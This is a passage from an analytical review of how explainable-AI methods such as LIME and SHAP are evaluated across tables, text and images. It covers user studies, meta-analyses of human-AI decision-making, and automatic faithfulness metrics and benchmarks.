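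Two further conditions tested whether the content of an explanation mattered. One showed randomly chosen features, and the other showed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp. The losses were 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with irrelevant ones, similar to those with real explanations. Without these conditions, researchers could mistake the effect of seeing any explanation for an effect of LIME or SHAP.

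The two experiments contradict each other less than the follow-up suggests. Amarasinghe and colleagues say explanations significantly improved accuracy in the earlier experiment, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. With 200 payments in the score condition and 300 for each explanation method, a rough 95% interval for SHAP's gain of 8.7 points runs from about 0 to 18. Both experiments are therefore compatible with a small gain or none.

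The change in the share of fraud doesn't explain the different estimates by itself. If we recalculate the follow-up's accuracy as though half the payments had been fraudulent, we get about 69% with the score alone and between 64% and 65% with the explanations. Explanations still appear to reduce accuracy, whereas in the first experiment they appeared to raise it. The other design changes or chance could be responsible. Because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, we can't tell how much each contributed.

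The order of the explanations may also have mattered. In the follow-up, the analysts saw SHAP before the other explanations, and saw the random and irrelevant features last. The researchers suggest that by then the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations that didn't help, which would make SHAP look slow by comparison.

These experiments also show that tables can differ greatly. The fraud model used 111 features, so an explanation with six weights covered about 5% of them. In that respect, it was closer to a five-word explanation of a long review than to an explanation of a short table. In the first experiment, LIME's explanations used only 34 of the features, while SHAP's used 89 and TreeInterpreter's used 107. One feature appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) suggests that repeating a feature this often gives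 analysts little help in telling fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. Someone who tested LIME only on a table with a dozen columns might miss this weakness.

### Two tables and one text in the same experiment

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) comes closest to a matched comparison of data types. The study used two sets of defendants' records, each with seven columns, and one set of short biographies. People predicted whether defendants in the ICPSR records would break the terms of their release before trial, and whether those in the COMPAS records would reoffend within two years. For each biography, they chose one of five professions.

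The researchers used the same kind of linear model for all three tasks. For each task, they recruited 1,296 crowd workers and assigned 216 to each of the same six conditions. One group worked without any help. Two groups saw the model's predictions and explanations only during training, and the other three also saw them while making the decisions that counted. Some explanations were static highlights, and others let people alter the input and see how the prediction changed.

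Each person judged 10 cases like those in the model's training data and 10 of a kind missing from it (younger defendants or shorter biographies). The table shows how accurate unaided people and the model were on the familiar kind, and the p-value for a difference in accuracy between the six conditions.

| | ICPSR (table) | COMPAS (table) | Biographies (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 60.9% | 60.0% | 63.5% |
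| Model alone | 68.4% | 65.5% | 84.1% |
| Model's lead | 7.5 points | 5.5 points | 20.6 points |
| Difference between conditions | p = .43 | p = .27 | p < .001 |

On the biographies, all three groups that had help while deciding did better than the groups without it. On the tables, no condition differed significantly from any other. Results were almost the same for the new kinds of case. Explanations therefore seem to have helped on text but not on tables, the reverse of what Hase and Bansal's estimates for LIME suggest.

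But everyone who saw explanations while deciding also saw the model's prediction, and no group saw the prediction alone. The improvement on text may therefore have come from the model's accurate predictions rather than the explanations. By the earlier formula for the effect of persuasion, if help made people adopt the model's answer in a random 30% of cases, their accuracy would rise by 0.3 × 20.6, or about 6.2 points, on the biographies, but by only 2.3 points on ICPSR and 1.7 on COMPAS.

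With 216 people judging 10 cases each, the standard error of a difference between two conditions is about 1.5 points if we treat all answers as independent. A gain of 6.2 points would be obvious, but a gain of 2 points would often go undetected. People who were equally willing to follow the model on text and tables could therefore show a clear gain on text and no significant gain on either table.

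The model's lead over unaided people, and so how much they could gain from following it, also depends on which cases the researchers choose. On short biographies, the lead fell from 20.6 points to 8.2 because the model did worse and unaided people did better. On younger defendants, unaided people were 0.9 points ahead of the model in ICPSR and 1.6 points behind it in COMPAS.

People's ratings did not match their accuracy. Interactive explanations made people more likely to call the help useful on both tables, but not on the biographies (p = .6). Yet they did not improve accuracy more than static explanations on any of the three tasks. A researcher relying on ratings would have concluded that interactivity was useful on tables, where no form of help had measurably improved decisions.

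The experiment also left other differences between the tables and the text. A random guess is right half the time on the defendants' records and one time in five on the biographies. Static explanations coloured all seven columns of a record but only the ten most important words of a biography. In the interactive versions, people could change a defendant's age with a slider, but they could only delete words from a biography. The two tables also had nearly the same task, so their similar results are weak evidence of how tables in general would compare with text.

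### What different participants can show

Liu and colleagues also interviewed 15 university students, each of whom worked on both the ICPSR records and the biographies while thinking aloud. Using the same people for both data types removes one source of confounding, differences between participants. The students were more confident about the biographies, which they thought contained enough information to identify a profession. They found some of the patterns in the defendants' records hard to accept, such as the model associating violent offences with keeping to the terms of release. These interviews can suggest why explanations fail, but the sample is too small to measure how often they do.

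Researchers can recruit large samples of crowd workers and draw them from the same pool for every task, but the comparison then applies to beginners. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers lack judges' experience with defendants. If a method helps crowd workers more with biographies than with criminal records, people who read criminal records every day may not show the same difference.

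Specialists can show whether explanations help in a real job, but there are few of them. Only three fraud analysts were available where the retailer used the model, so the researchers randomly assigned payments, rather than people, to the different conditions. The main results for decision time were the same after statistical adjustment for differences among the analysts. That supports conclusions about these three analysts, but it can't show how much others would differ from them.

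Specialists are also usually expert in only one task. A fraud analyst is a layperson when judging film reviews, so testing the same analysts on both tasks would change their expertise along with the data type. Recruiting professional critics for the reviews would keep the level of expertise high but change the people. Comparing radiologists reading scans with loan officers reading applications raises the same problem.

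Medicine looks like a way around this, because many doctors use written notes, tables of test results and scans in the same job. However, researchers have rarely taken advantage of it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* examined 82 studies, and by its main count only two used more than one data type. One combined graphs, tables and text, and the other combined tables and video. (The review's own list also places a third study under both tables and video.)

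The review separately counts eight studies that used both tables and time series, because they drew on raw health records that follow a patient over time. Adding these raises the count, but displaying several types of data together does not test how useful explanations are on each type. That comparison would require the same doctors to use the same method on each type, with and without explanations.

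Most of the healthcare evidence concerns a few data types. Tables appeared in 35 studies, images in 27, and text in only four. Thirty studies included more than one user group, which helps show how experience changes the results, but most recorded nothing about participants' knowledge of machine learning. Only four explicitly compared explanation methods. So even within one profession, a difference between studies of tables and studies of images could come from the medical specialty, the participants' experience or the explanation method rather than the data type.

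### Whether data type has an effect of its own

There are good reasons to expect data type to matter in itself. LIME alters words and columns differently, and words recur across inputs less often than columns do. If these differences matter enough, a method's gains should be more similar across tables than between tables and text.

Alternatively, data type may mostly stand in for other things that vary between tasks, such as how much people know and how accurate the model is. Gains from explanations should then vary widely within each data type, and might be similar for a familiar table and a familiar text. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Chen, Liao and colleagues, gives a reason to expect this. People decide when to override an AI by weighing its output against their own intuition, which may come from knowledge of the subject or from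 experience with the task.

For decisions made with a model's advice, the evidence favours this second explanation. Wang and Yin found large differences between two tables, and the reanalysis found large differences between two text tasks. The model's lead alone could explain the pattern in Liu and colleagues' results. Liu and colleagues' participants also showed more insight into the task they knew better. On ordinary biographies, they agreed with the model about 20 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but on ordinary defendants' records they were no more likely to agree with it when it was right.

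The case for familiarity is weaker when people predict a model's output. In Hase and Bansal's study, LIME's estimated gain was smaller on film reviews than on income data, although the students presumably knew more about the language of reviews than about strangers' incomes. Familiarity could still have reduced the gain on reviews if participants judged the sentiment for themselves, but LIME's way of altering words is just as plausible a cause.

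Researchers comparing text with tables can choose tasks that are about equally familiar and models that are about equally accurate, but some differences are part of the data type and shouldn't be removed. If they limited film reviews to a dozen distinct words to match a table with a dozen columns, the result would no longer apply to ordinary reviews. A developer who wants to know whether LIME will help with real text needs results from text with its usual large vocabulary, while a researcher who wants to know why LIME helps less with text may want to vary the vocabulary separately. Both would need several datasets of each type to tell an effect of text from a peculiarity of film reviews.

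## Pooling studies of different data types

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate experiments, so it can cover more datasets than any one team could test. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) combined nine articles about people making decisions with an AI's help. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues concluded that AI help with explanations is more effective on text than on tables. Hase and Bansal's estimates suggest the opposite for LIME, that it is more effective on tables than on text.

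Schemmer and colleagues found 393 articles in February 2022. They kept classification experiments that reported people's average accuracy, tested different people in each condition, and gave enough detail to calculate an effect. The nine remaining articles contained 44 treatments, meaning groups of people who received a particular kind of help.

### How the pooling works

The experiments used different tasks, so a meta-analysis first puts their results on a common scale:

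standardised effect = (accuracy with explained AI − accuracy in the comparison group) / standard deviation of people's accuracy

In Alufaisan and colleagues' income experiment, people given an AI's advice and an Anchor rule were right 73% of the time, compared with 64% for unaided people. The standard deviation was about 11.5 points, so the 9-point difference is a standardised effect of 9 / 11.5, or 0.78.

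A weakness of this scale is that the size of an effect depends partly on the number of questions, because luck affects scores more in a short test. If someone has a 70% chance of getting each question right, their score has a standard deviation of about 14 points over 10 questions, but only 7 points over 40. If people differ only by luck, a gain of 7 points is a standardised effect of about 0.5 in the short test and 1 in the long one. A study of text can therefore show a larger effect than a study of tables just because its test had more questions.

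The next step is to average the effects, giving more weight to precise ones. In a random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study, each weight is

weight = 1 / (v + τ²)

Here v is the variance that comes from testing a limited number of people, and τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies. Schemmer and colleagues included one treatment from an experiment on dog breeds with about 300 people and another from an experiment on insulin doses with 23. If τ² were zero, the dog-breed treatment would count 19 times as much as the insulin one. With their estimate of 0.07, it counts about 3.6 times as much, because even a very large study measures the effect in only one setting.

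To estimate τ², they used Q, the statistic from the heterogeneity test. For 11 treatments, chance alone would give a Q of about 10, and the actual value was 23.24. The excess, as a share of the total, is called I²:

I² = (23.24 − 10) / 23.24 = 57%

So by this estimate, about 57% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between studies.

The average has a confidence interval, which shows how precisely we know the average. A developer planning a new system needs the prediction interval, which is the range in which the true effect of a new, comparable study should lie:

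prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier close to 2 when there are many studies. More studies reduce SE but not τ², so the confidence interval can become very narrow while the prediction interval stays wide.

### Explained AI compared with two baselines

Schemmer and colleagues made two main comparisons, one with people who had no AI and one with people who saw the AI's advice without an explanation.

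| Explained AI compared with | Treatments | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Prediction interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 33 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 | −0.54 to 1.71 | 85% |
| Unexplained AI | 11 | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 | −0.59 to 0.74 | 57% |

AI with explanations clearly helps on average compared with no AI. But if the true effects follow a normal distribution with the estimated average and variance, about one in seven of them is negative.

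The second row shows the effect of the explanations alone, which averages close to zero. By the same calculation, about four in ten true effects are negative. These results therefore give little indication of whether adding explanations to an AI that already gives advice will help or harm. With only 11 treatments, the estimate of τ² is uncertain (95% interval 0.01 to 0.54), so this prediction interval is rough.

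### The claim that text does better than tables

Schemmer and colleagues compared data types by pooling the treatments on tables separately from those on text. They left out images, which only two articles had used.

| Data type | Articles | Treatments | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 2 | 8 | 0.01 | −0.24 to 0.26 | −0.77 to 0.79 |
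| Text | 4 | 23 | 0.72 | 0.50 to 0.93 | −0.26 to 1.69 |

The paper tested the difference between the averages directly, which avoids the mistake of comparing their significance levels. The averages differ by 0.71, with a standard error of about 0.17 (p < .0001).

However, both averages come from comparisons with unaided people, so the gap of 0.71 includes any difference in how much the AI's advice helped. The text results suggest that advice accounts for much of the gap. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, although a score such as "90% sure" gives no reason for an output. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the three treatments with only a confidence score had an average effect of 0.85. The other 11, which added highlighted text or written reasons in at least some cases, averaged 0.78. Five of those 11 used explanations by human experts, so they don't test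 an explanation method.

The comparison with unexplained AI would be the right one for judging transfer, but there is little data for it. All three text treatments come from one article, on toxic online comments, and the six table treatments come from three articles. Pooling the published effects in the same way gives roughly 0.14 for tables (−0.39 to 0.68) and −0.03 for text (−0.28 to 0.22). The estimate for tables is now higher, but the intervals are so wide that the order means little.

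Even when read as a comparison of the combined effect of advice and explanations, the result rests on few tasks. Four of the nine articles used tables and four used text, including Liu, Lai and Tan's, which used both. But two of the articles on tables had no unaided group, so only Alufaisan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues contribute to the average for tables. Seven of their eight treatments involve predicting what criminal defendants will do. The eighth is the income experiment, and its effect of 0.78 is higher than the average for text. The other seven average about −0.1 and differ from one another no more than expected by chance.

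The text results vary even more, with effects of about −0.3 for toxic comments and between 1.2 and 1.7 for fake hotel reviews. That spread is more than twice the gap between the averages for text and tables.

The very low p-value also depends on counting the 31 treatments as independent evidence. Fourteen of the 23 text treatments come from Bansal and colleagues, who used three tasks. If their book reviews suited AI help, all five treatments that used them would benefit. Schemmer and colleagues divided each shared control group among its treatments to avoid counting the same people several times, but five treatments with the same reviews and the same AI are still not independent.

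Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) addressed this problem in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* with a three-level model, which separates variation between treatments in the same experiment from variation between experiments. A cruder remedy is to average the treatments within each experiment, which leaves four experiments on tables and six on text. With equal weights, the gap is still about 0.64, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.5 (p ≈ .11), so the data are compatible with either a large advantage for text or none.

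Some of the standard deviations also appear to be wrong. Schemmer and colleagues had to calculate many of them from published error bars, and they seem to have used the control groups' sizes after dividing them. For Liu and colleagues' biographies, they list a standard deviation of 4.7 points for unaided people and 15.0 for people with help. Everyone judged 10 biographies of the familiar kind, so chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 15 points in both groups. Correcting this lowers the effect of static explanations on the biographies only from 0.69 to about 0.66, but the same error would inflate other effects too.

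### Why the LIME results can point the other way

The results of Hase and Bansal and those of Schemmer and colleagues can both be true because they come from different comparisons. Hase and Bansal tested people's predictions of a model's output with and without explanations, whereas Schemmer and colleagues compared the decisions people made with an AI that gave explanations to those they made without AI.

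Suppose LIME raises people's accuracy at predicting a model's output from 70% to 80% on tabular data and has no effect on text. Unaided people make the right decision 60% of the time on both, while the model is right 65% of the time on tabular data and 85% on text. If people adopt the model's answer in a random half of cases, their accuracy rises by 2.5 points on tabular data and 12.5 on text. LIME would then look better on tabular data if the study measured prediction, but better on text if it compared people's decisions with those of unaided people, even though the explanations didn't influence anyone's decisions.

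On income records, which appear in both sources, the results don't even point in different directions. LIME's largest gain in Hase and Bansal's experiment was on income records, and income was also the only table task on which Schemmer and colleagues found a clear benefit. (The explanation there was an Anchor rule, and most of the benefit may have come from the advice.)

The choice of baseline can reverse a comparison of data types without any change in the outcome. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy on several tasks, including these two:

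| | Fake hotel reviews (text) | Bird species (images) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with the AI | 69% | 90% |
| Gain over people alone | 14 points | 9 points |
| Gain over the better of the two | −4 points | 9 points |

AI help improved people's performance more on text than on images. The combination of people and AI did better on images than whichever of the two was better alone, but worse on text.

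Their full meta-analysis covered 370 effects from 106 experiments. The gain from AI help, compared with people working alone, differed significantly between data types, but whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. The gain also tended to be larger when the AI was better than people at the task. This fits the idea that the advantage of text in Schemmer and colleagues' analysis came largely from the AI's advice rather than its explanations.

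A later meta-analysis found a different result for explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI. The gain over unaided people was associated with both data type (p = .003) and the presence of an explanation (p = .002). But these tests compare different studies, and AI systems that give explanations may differ from the rest in other ways, such as accuracy. The researchers call the tests exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they examined. They also tested each factor separately, so the results don't show whether explanations help more on one data type than on another.

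### A larger set of studies

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 27 articles, three times as many as Schemmer and colleagues. Like them, he included only classification tasks and experiments in which each participant received one kind of help. He excluded studies in which people predicted the model's output, so his results don't directly measure simulatability.

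| Explained AI compared with | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| Unexplained AI | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

The added gain from explanations is statistically significant here (p = .02) but small. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of about one percentage point.

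The estimate has barely changed as the evidence has grown. An earlier version with 14 papers, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), also found an average of 0.09, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. The newer result is statistically significant because its interval is narrower. Schemmer and colleagues' estimate of 0.07 is similar, but the three analyses share many experiments, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

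Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, but Haag did not. He could therefore use Bansal and colleagues' experiments to measure what explanations added to advice that already came with a confidence score, which is closer to the question of whether an explanation method is useful.

Haag does not give a prediction interval, but if his 68 comparisons with unexplained AI were about equally precise, his figures would imply a τ² of about 0.05 and a prediction interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.5. Much of this variation comes from the five most unusual results. When he removed them, I² fell from 50% to 15% and the average was 0.10. But those five may be the settings in which explanations help or harm most, so removing them doesn't help a developer decide which settings to avoid.

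Some of the average gain may also come from weaknesses in the experiments. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment, participants excluded after assignment, and selective reporting. In the comparison with unexplained AI, the average effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in high-risk studies, a significant difference (p = .02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The pattern did not appear in the comparison with unaided people, where low-risk studies had the larger average effect.

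Explanations could seem more useful on one data type only because studies of it tend to be less rigorous. Suppose all the studies on tables had a low risk of bias and all those on text had a high risk. Text would then appear to have an advantage of 0.23, based on Haag's averages, even if data type had no effect.

Haag also compared kinds of explanation. The average gain over unexplained AI was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactual inputs, a group in which he included Anchor rules. Only the gain for feature attribution differed significantly from zero, but the differences between the three kinds were not significant (p = .49). Haag concludes that the type of explanation doesn't systematically affect performance, though the interval for counterfactual inputs runs from −0.26 to 0.21. Feature attribution could therefore still have a moderate advantage over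 counterfactual inputs.

His subgroup analyses covered only risk of bias and kind of explanation, not data type, so this larger collection of studies neither supports nor contradicts the claim about text and tables. His result for feature attribution also cannot settle whether LIME transfers between data types, because an average over tables, text and images could hide a gain on one and a loss on another.

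### Results within a single data type

Reviewing studies of only one data type removes data type as a source of variation. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 image-based user studies of saliency maps, a term she uses to include Grad-CAM and other heatmaps. The studies used very different tasks and measures, so she compared their findings without calculating a pooled effect.

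Of the 47 studies that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 55% reported a benefit, 30% reported a harmful effect and 70% reported no effect. These figures add up to more than 100% because a study counts once for each kind of result it reported, such as a benefit overall and a harmful effect in one condition. They therefore can't show how large or how common the benefits are.

Whether heatmaps helped people depended heavily on the task. In tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output or looking for faults, heatmaps were usually more helpful when the AI was wrong. In tasks about the image, such as diagnosing a disease, they helped only when the AI was right. Müller attributes this to people using heatmaps to notice errors in the first kind of task and to find the relevant part of the image in the second. The choice of explanation method and the quality of the heatmaps had surprisingly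 little effect.

A simple count of studies can exaggerate the influence of the explanation method relative to the AI's accuracy, because researchers had far more chances to find an effect of the method. They deliberately varied the method in 79% of the studies and the AI's accuracy in 13%. The method affected the results in 53% of the studies, while the AI's accuracy did so in 21%. Individual studies also rarely used more than one task, so the task's influence is visible only when comparing studies.

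Even studies that give people the same instructions can involve different tasks. In three of the studies, people had to predict an image classifier's output. Heatmaps helped them when the classifier relied on a misleading feature and when it had learned to distinguish two similar kinds of leaf. The heatmaps did not help when the classifier kept confusing two species of fox, probably because they looked almost the same whether it was right or wrong. A meta-analysis that coded all three studies as "images, predicting the model" would leave this difference unexplained. Comparing them with text studies in which the classifier had an obvious fault could then make the effect of the fault look like an effect of the data type.

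## Replacing people with automatic scores or simulated users

A meta-analysis can only combine existing human tests, and most explanation methods have few or none on most data types. Computers can test far more combinations of method and data type. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 feature attribution methods on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, which are sets of points marking the surface of an object. The study calculated 378,000 scores across 7,560 combinations of methods, models, datasets and metrics.

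Researchers replace people with either automatic scores or simulated users. Automatic scores use the model's outputs to measure properties of an explanation, usually its faithfulness. Simulated users are models that take a prediction test in place of human participants. To use either one to judge whether an explanation method transfers between data types, we need to know whether it measures the same thing on each type and whether its results agree with people's.

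### Scoring an explanation by removing words

Most faithfulness scores depend on removing parts of the input and checking how much the model's output changes. Two common ones are comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the highlighted parts)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(highlighted parts alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much removing the highlighted parts lowers p, the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Sufficiency is how much keeping only those parts lowers p. A good explanation highlights the parts that matter, so it has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero.

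The invented sentence model from earlier gave "not very good" a 0.2 probability of being positive, and so a 0.8 probability of being negative. The table shows the scores of three explanations that each highlight one word.

| Highlighted word | p without it | Comprehensiveness | p with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "good" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
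| "very" | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Comprehensiveness ranks the words sensibly, with "not" first and "very", which the model ignores, last. But sufficiency ranks "very" equal to "not" and above "good". The output depends on "not" and "good" together, so neither word is enough alone, and keeping only "very" has the same effect as keeping nothing.

The two scores also favour different explanations on real models. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared explanations that highlight single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases. It used two language models, two text tasks (fact checking and judging whether one sentence follows from another) and three ways of calculating importance, which made 12 comparisons. Single words had the highest comprehensiveness in 7 of them, and pairs of phrases had the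 best sufficiency in 7.

Studies can even differ on whether a higher score is better. Sun and colleagues recorded whether the model's answer changed, rather than how far its probability fell, and counted an explanation as sufficient when the answer stayed the same. Higher sufficiency is therefore better on their scale but worse on the one above.

### How the replacement changes the score

A metric that removes part of an input has to replace it with something, as LIME and SHAP do, and the score can depend on the replacement. Suppose an explanation in the earlier income example highlights the manager's 50 weekly hours. Comprehensiveness is 0.4 if the metric replaces them with the population average of 40, but zero if it uses the average among managers of 48, because the model treats everyone above 45 hours alike.

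For both text and images, an explanation's score can depend on how the metric removes what the explanation highlights. Suppose a review classifier has learned that very short reviews are usually complaints, and gives a certain review a 0.8 probability of being negative. Deleting the highlighted words leaves a short text and lowers the probability to 0.6, while replacing them with placeholders keeps the length and lowers it to 0.3. The explanation's comprehensiveness, which is the drop in probability, is therefore 0.2 with deletion and 0.5 with placeholders. On images, a metric that paints the highlighted pixels black will hardly alter a picture of a black cat, so an explanation that correctly highlights the cat may get a low score.

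Sarpong and Commey list common replacements, including zeros, an average, a blurred image and a paraphrased sentence. A blurred image keeps the rough shapes and colours, whereas a paraphrase is supposed to keep the whole meaning. A benchmark that uses each data type's usual replacement may give explanations different scores partly because one replacement removes more information than another.

A metric can also favour methods that work the way it does. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME, SHAP and feature ablation on 32 tabular datasets. Feature ablation replaces one column at a time with its average and uses the change in output as the column's score. One of the study's faithfulness metrics also replaces columns and checks whether the output changes in line with the scores. Feature ablation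 often scored between 0.98 and the maximum of 1 on this metric, which Pereira and colleagues attribute to the similarity.

A second faithfulness metric, selectivity, gave almost no reason to prefer any of the three. It removes columns in order of importance and measures how much of the output remains, so lower is better. These are the average scores for models of middling accuracy, on rows that all the models classified correctly:

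| Method | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.03 | 0.52 |

Someone choosing a method would reject LIME if they used only the first metric, but would see no difference if they used only the second. LIME was also generally the most stable of the three methods when the researchers changed the inputs slightly. Stability alone is weak evidence that a method is good, because a method that gave every input the same explanation would be perfectly stable.

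Klein and colleagues found that metrics of the same property often disagree on images. They checked whether these metrics ranked each explanation method more consistently than random rankings would. The metrics did so in only about 27% of cases for four of the methods, including DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a reference input. For SHAP, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases. The amount of disagreement varied little across types of data.

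### When the same score has a different meaning

Some scores have a different range on each data type. One measure of an explanation's complexity is its entropy, which is low when a few features have nearly all the weight and high when many features share it. The maximum entropy is the natural logarithm of the number of features, so in Pereira and colleagues' study it was 1.4 for the smallest table, which had 4 columns, and 7.5 for the largest, which had 1,776. Across their datasets, complexity correlated with the number of features at 0.71. For the same reason, a long review would probably get a higher score than a short table row, even if people found its explanation no harder to read.

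On images, complexity scores can contradict what people see. Klein and colleagues found that three such metrics rated Grad-CAM's highlighting as especially complex, although it usually marks one smooth region. The metrics treat every pixel separately, so a region of ten thousand pixels counts as ten thousand features. Klein and colleagues suggest that this may have worked on the small images researchers first proposed the metrics for, but not on larger ones.

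Faithfulness scores also depend on how many categories the model can choose from. If an input contains no useful information, a model with two categories may give each a probability of 0.5, whereas a model with 1,000 may give each about 0.001. Removing everything important from an input can therefore lower the probability much further for the model with 1,000 categories. Dividing the fall in probability by the largest possible fall would help, but researchers would still have to decide what an input with no useful information looks like.

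### Whether the order of methods holds

Researchers often compare ranks instead of scores to avoid problems of scale, but ranks can also change a great deal even when the data type stays the same. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked eight methods on image classifiers, using six models and four datasets. They removed pixels starting with either the most or the least important, and measured how quickly accuracy fell.

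To see how well the rankings agreed, they calculated Spearman correlations and called those above 0.8 strong:

| What changed | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Model | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of removing pixels | 0 of 9 |

The rankings have something in common across models and datasets, since two random orders of eight methods would have a correlation above 0.8 less than 2% of the time. But a developer can't rely on them. Guided Backpropagation, a method that highlights pixels by following positive signals back through the network, did very well with one type of model on everyday photographs but was third worst with the same type of model on food images. Rankings were much steadier when Duan and colleagues compared versions of one model saved at different points in its training.

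If rankings vary this much among images, a benchmark with one dataset and one model per data type can't show much about the data type. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) used this design for audio recordings, photographs and three-dimensional medical scans. The paper's method divides a signal into wavelets, which are patterns of different sizes and positions, and scores those instead of individual pixels or moments of sound. It works on all three data types but not on text, which has no wavelet decomposition.

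They added parts to an empty input in order of importance and measured the model's average confidence along the way, called the insertion score. The deletion score is the average confidence while removing parts from the full input in the same order. Faithfulness is insertion minus deletion, so higher is better. (Three of the published differences don't match the scores they come from, so the table uses recalculated values.)

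| Method | Audio | Photographs | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.22 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.18 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.07 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| Saliency maps | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients on wavelets | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad on wavelets | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

*Integrated Gradients* ranks first on audio and last on both photographs and scans. The type of data may not be the reason, because each type also had its own model and task. On the scans, most of the methods score almost the same. The model sorted the scans into only two categories, and its average confidence during deletion stayed between 0.62 and 0.74 for every method. On the photographs, which had 1,000 categories, average confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.30.

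Few benchmarks have included tabular data alongside other data types. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) applied the same faithfulness metrics to images and text, and *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) covered images, text and tabular data. *DeepFaith* ranked 15 methods on images and 9 on text and tabular data, averaging each method's rank across ten faithfulness metrics. The next table shows the seven methods used on all three data types, with ranks averaged separately over six image tasks and four text tasks. The two tabular datasets have their own columns because their results differ so much.

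| Method | Images (of 15) | Text (of 9) | Health survey (of 9) | Wholesale customers (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6.5 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.3 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| SHAP | 8.2 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| Occlusion | 8.8 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| LIME | 9.4 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Saliency maps | 11.6 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

DeepFaith, the researchers' own method, came first or joint first on every task. It is a neural network trained to produce explanations, using examples from other methods that did well on the ten metrics. Its training objective also rewards the property that those metrics measure. Its results show that a network can learn to do well on these metrics for all three data types, but they give little evidence about whether people would find the explanations more useful.

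For the other six methods, the conclusion about whether rankings carry over from text to tables depends on which table researchers use. The methods' ranking on text has a Spearman correlation of about 0.6 with their ranking on the health survey, which alone would suggest that rankings carry over fairly well. The correlation with their ranking on the wholesale data is about −0.8, which alone would suggest that rankings nearly reverse. (Adding the two methods that Guo and colleagues ran only on text and tables changes the correlations to about 0.2 and −0.8.) The rankings on the two tables have a correlation of about −0.4 with each other.

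The nine methods' ranks on the health survey average only 3.5. Nine ranks without ties would average 5, so many of the methods probably tied and shared the better rank. The model predicts people's age group, and the example explanation that Guo and colleagues show gives age as the most important column. When one column almost determines the output, most methods will find it. LIME's average rank of 4.7 is joint last, although it would be slightly better than average if there were no ties.

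LIME's ranks are only weak support for Hase and Bansal's results. LIME came last of the nine methods on film reviews with both text models and third on the wholesale table, but it also came joint last on the health survey, which doesn't fit a simple advantage on tables. Its poor rank on reviews could be due to Guo and colleagues running it with only ten altered copies per input, while LIME's own software makes 5,000 by default. Ten copies may be enough for a table with a handful of columns, but they can't determine separate weights for the words in a long review.

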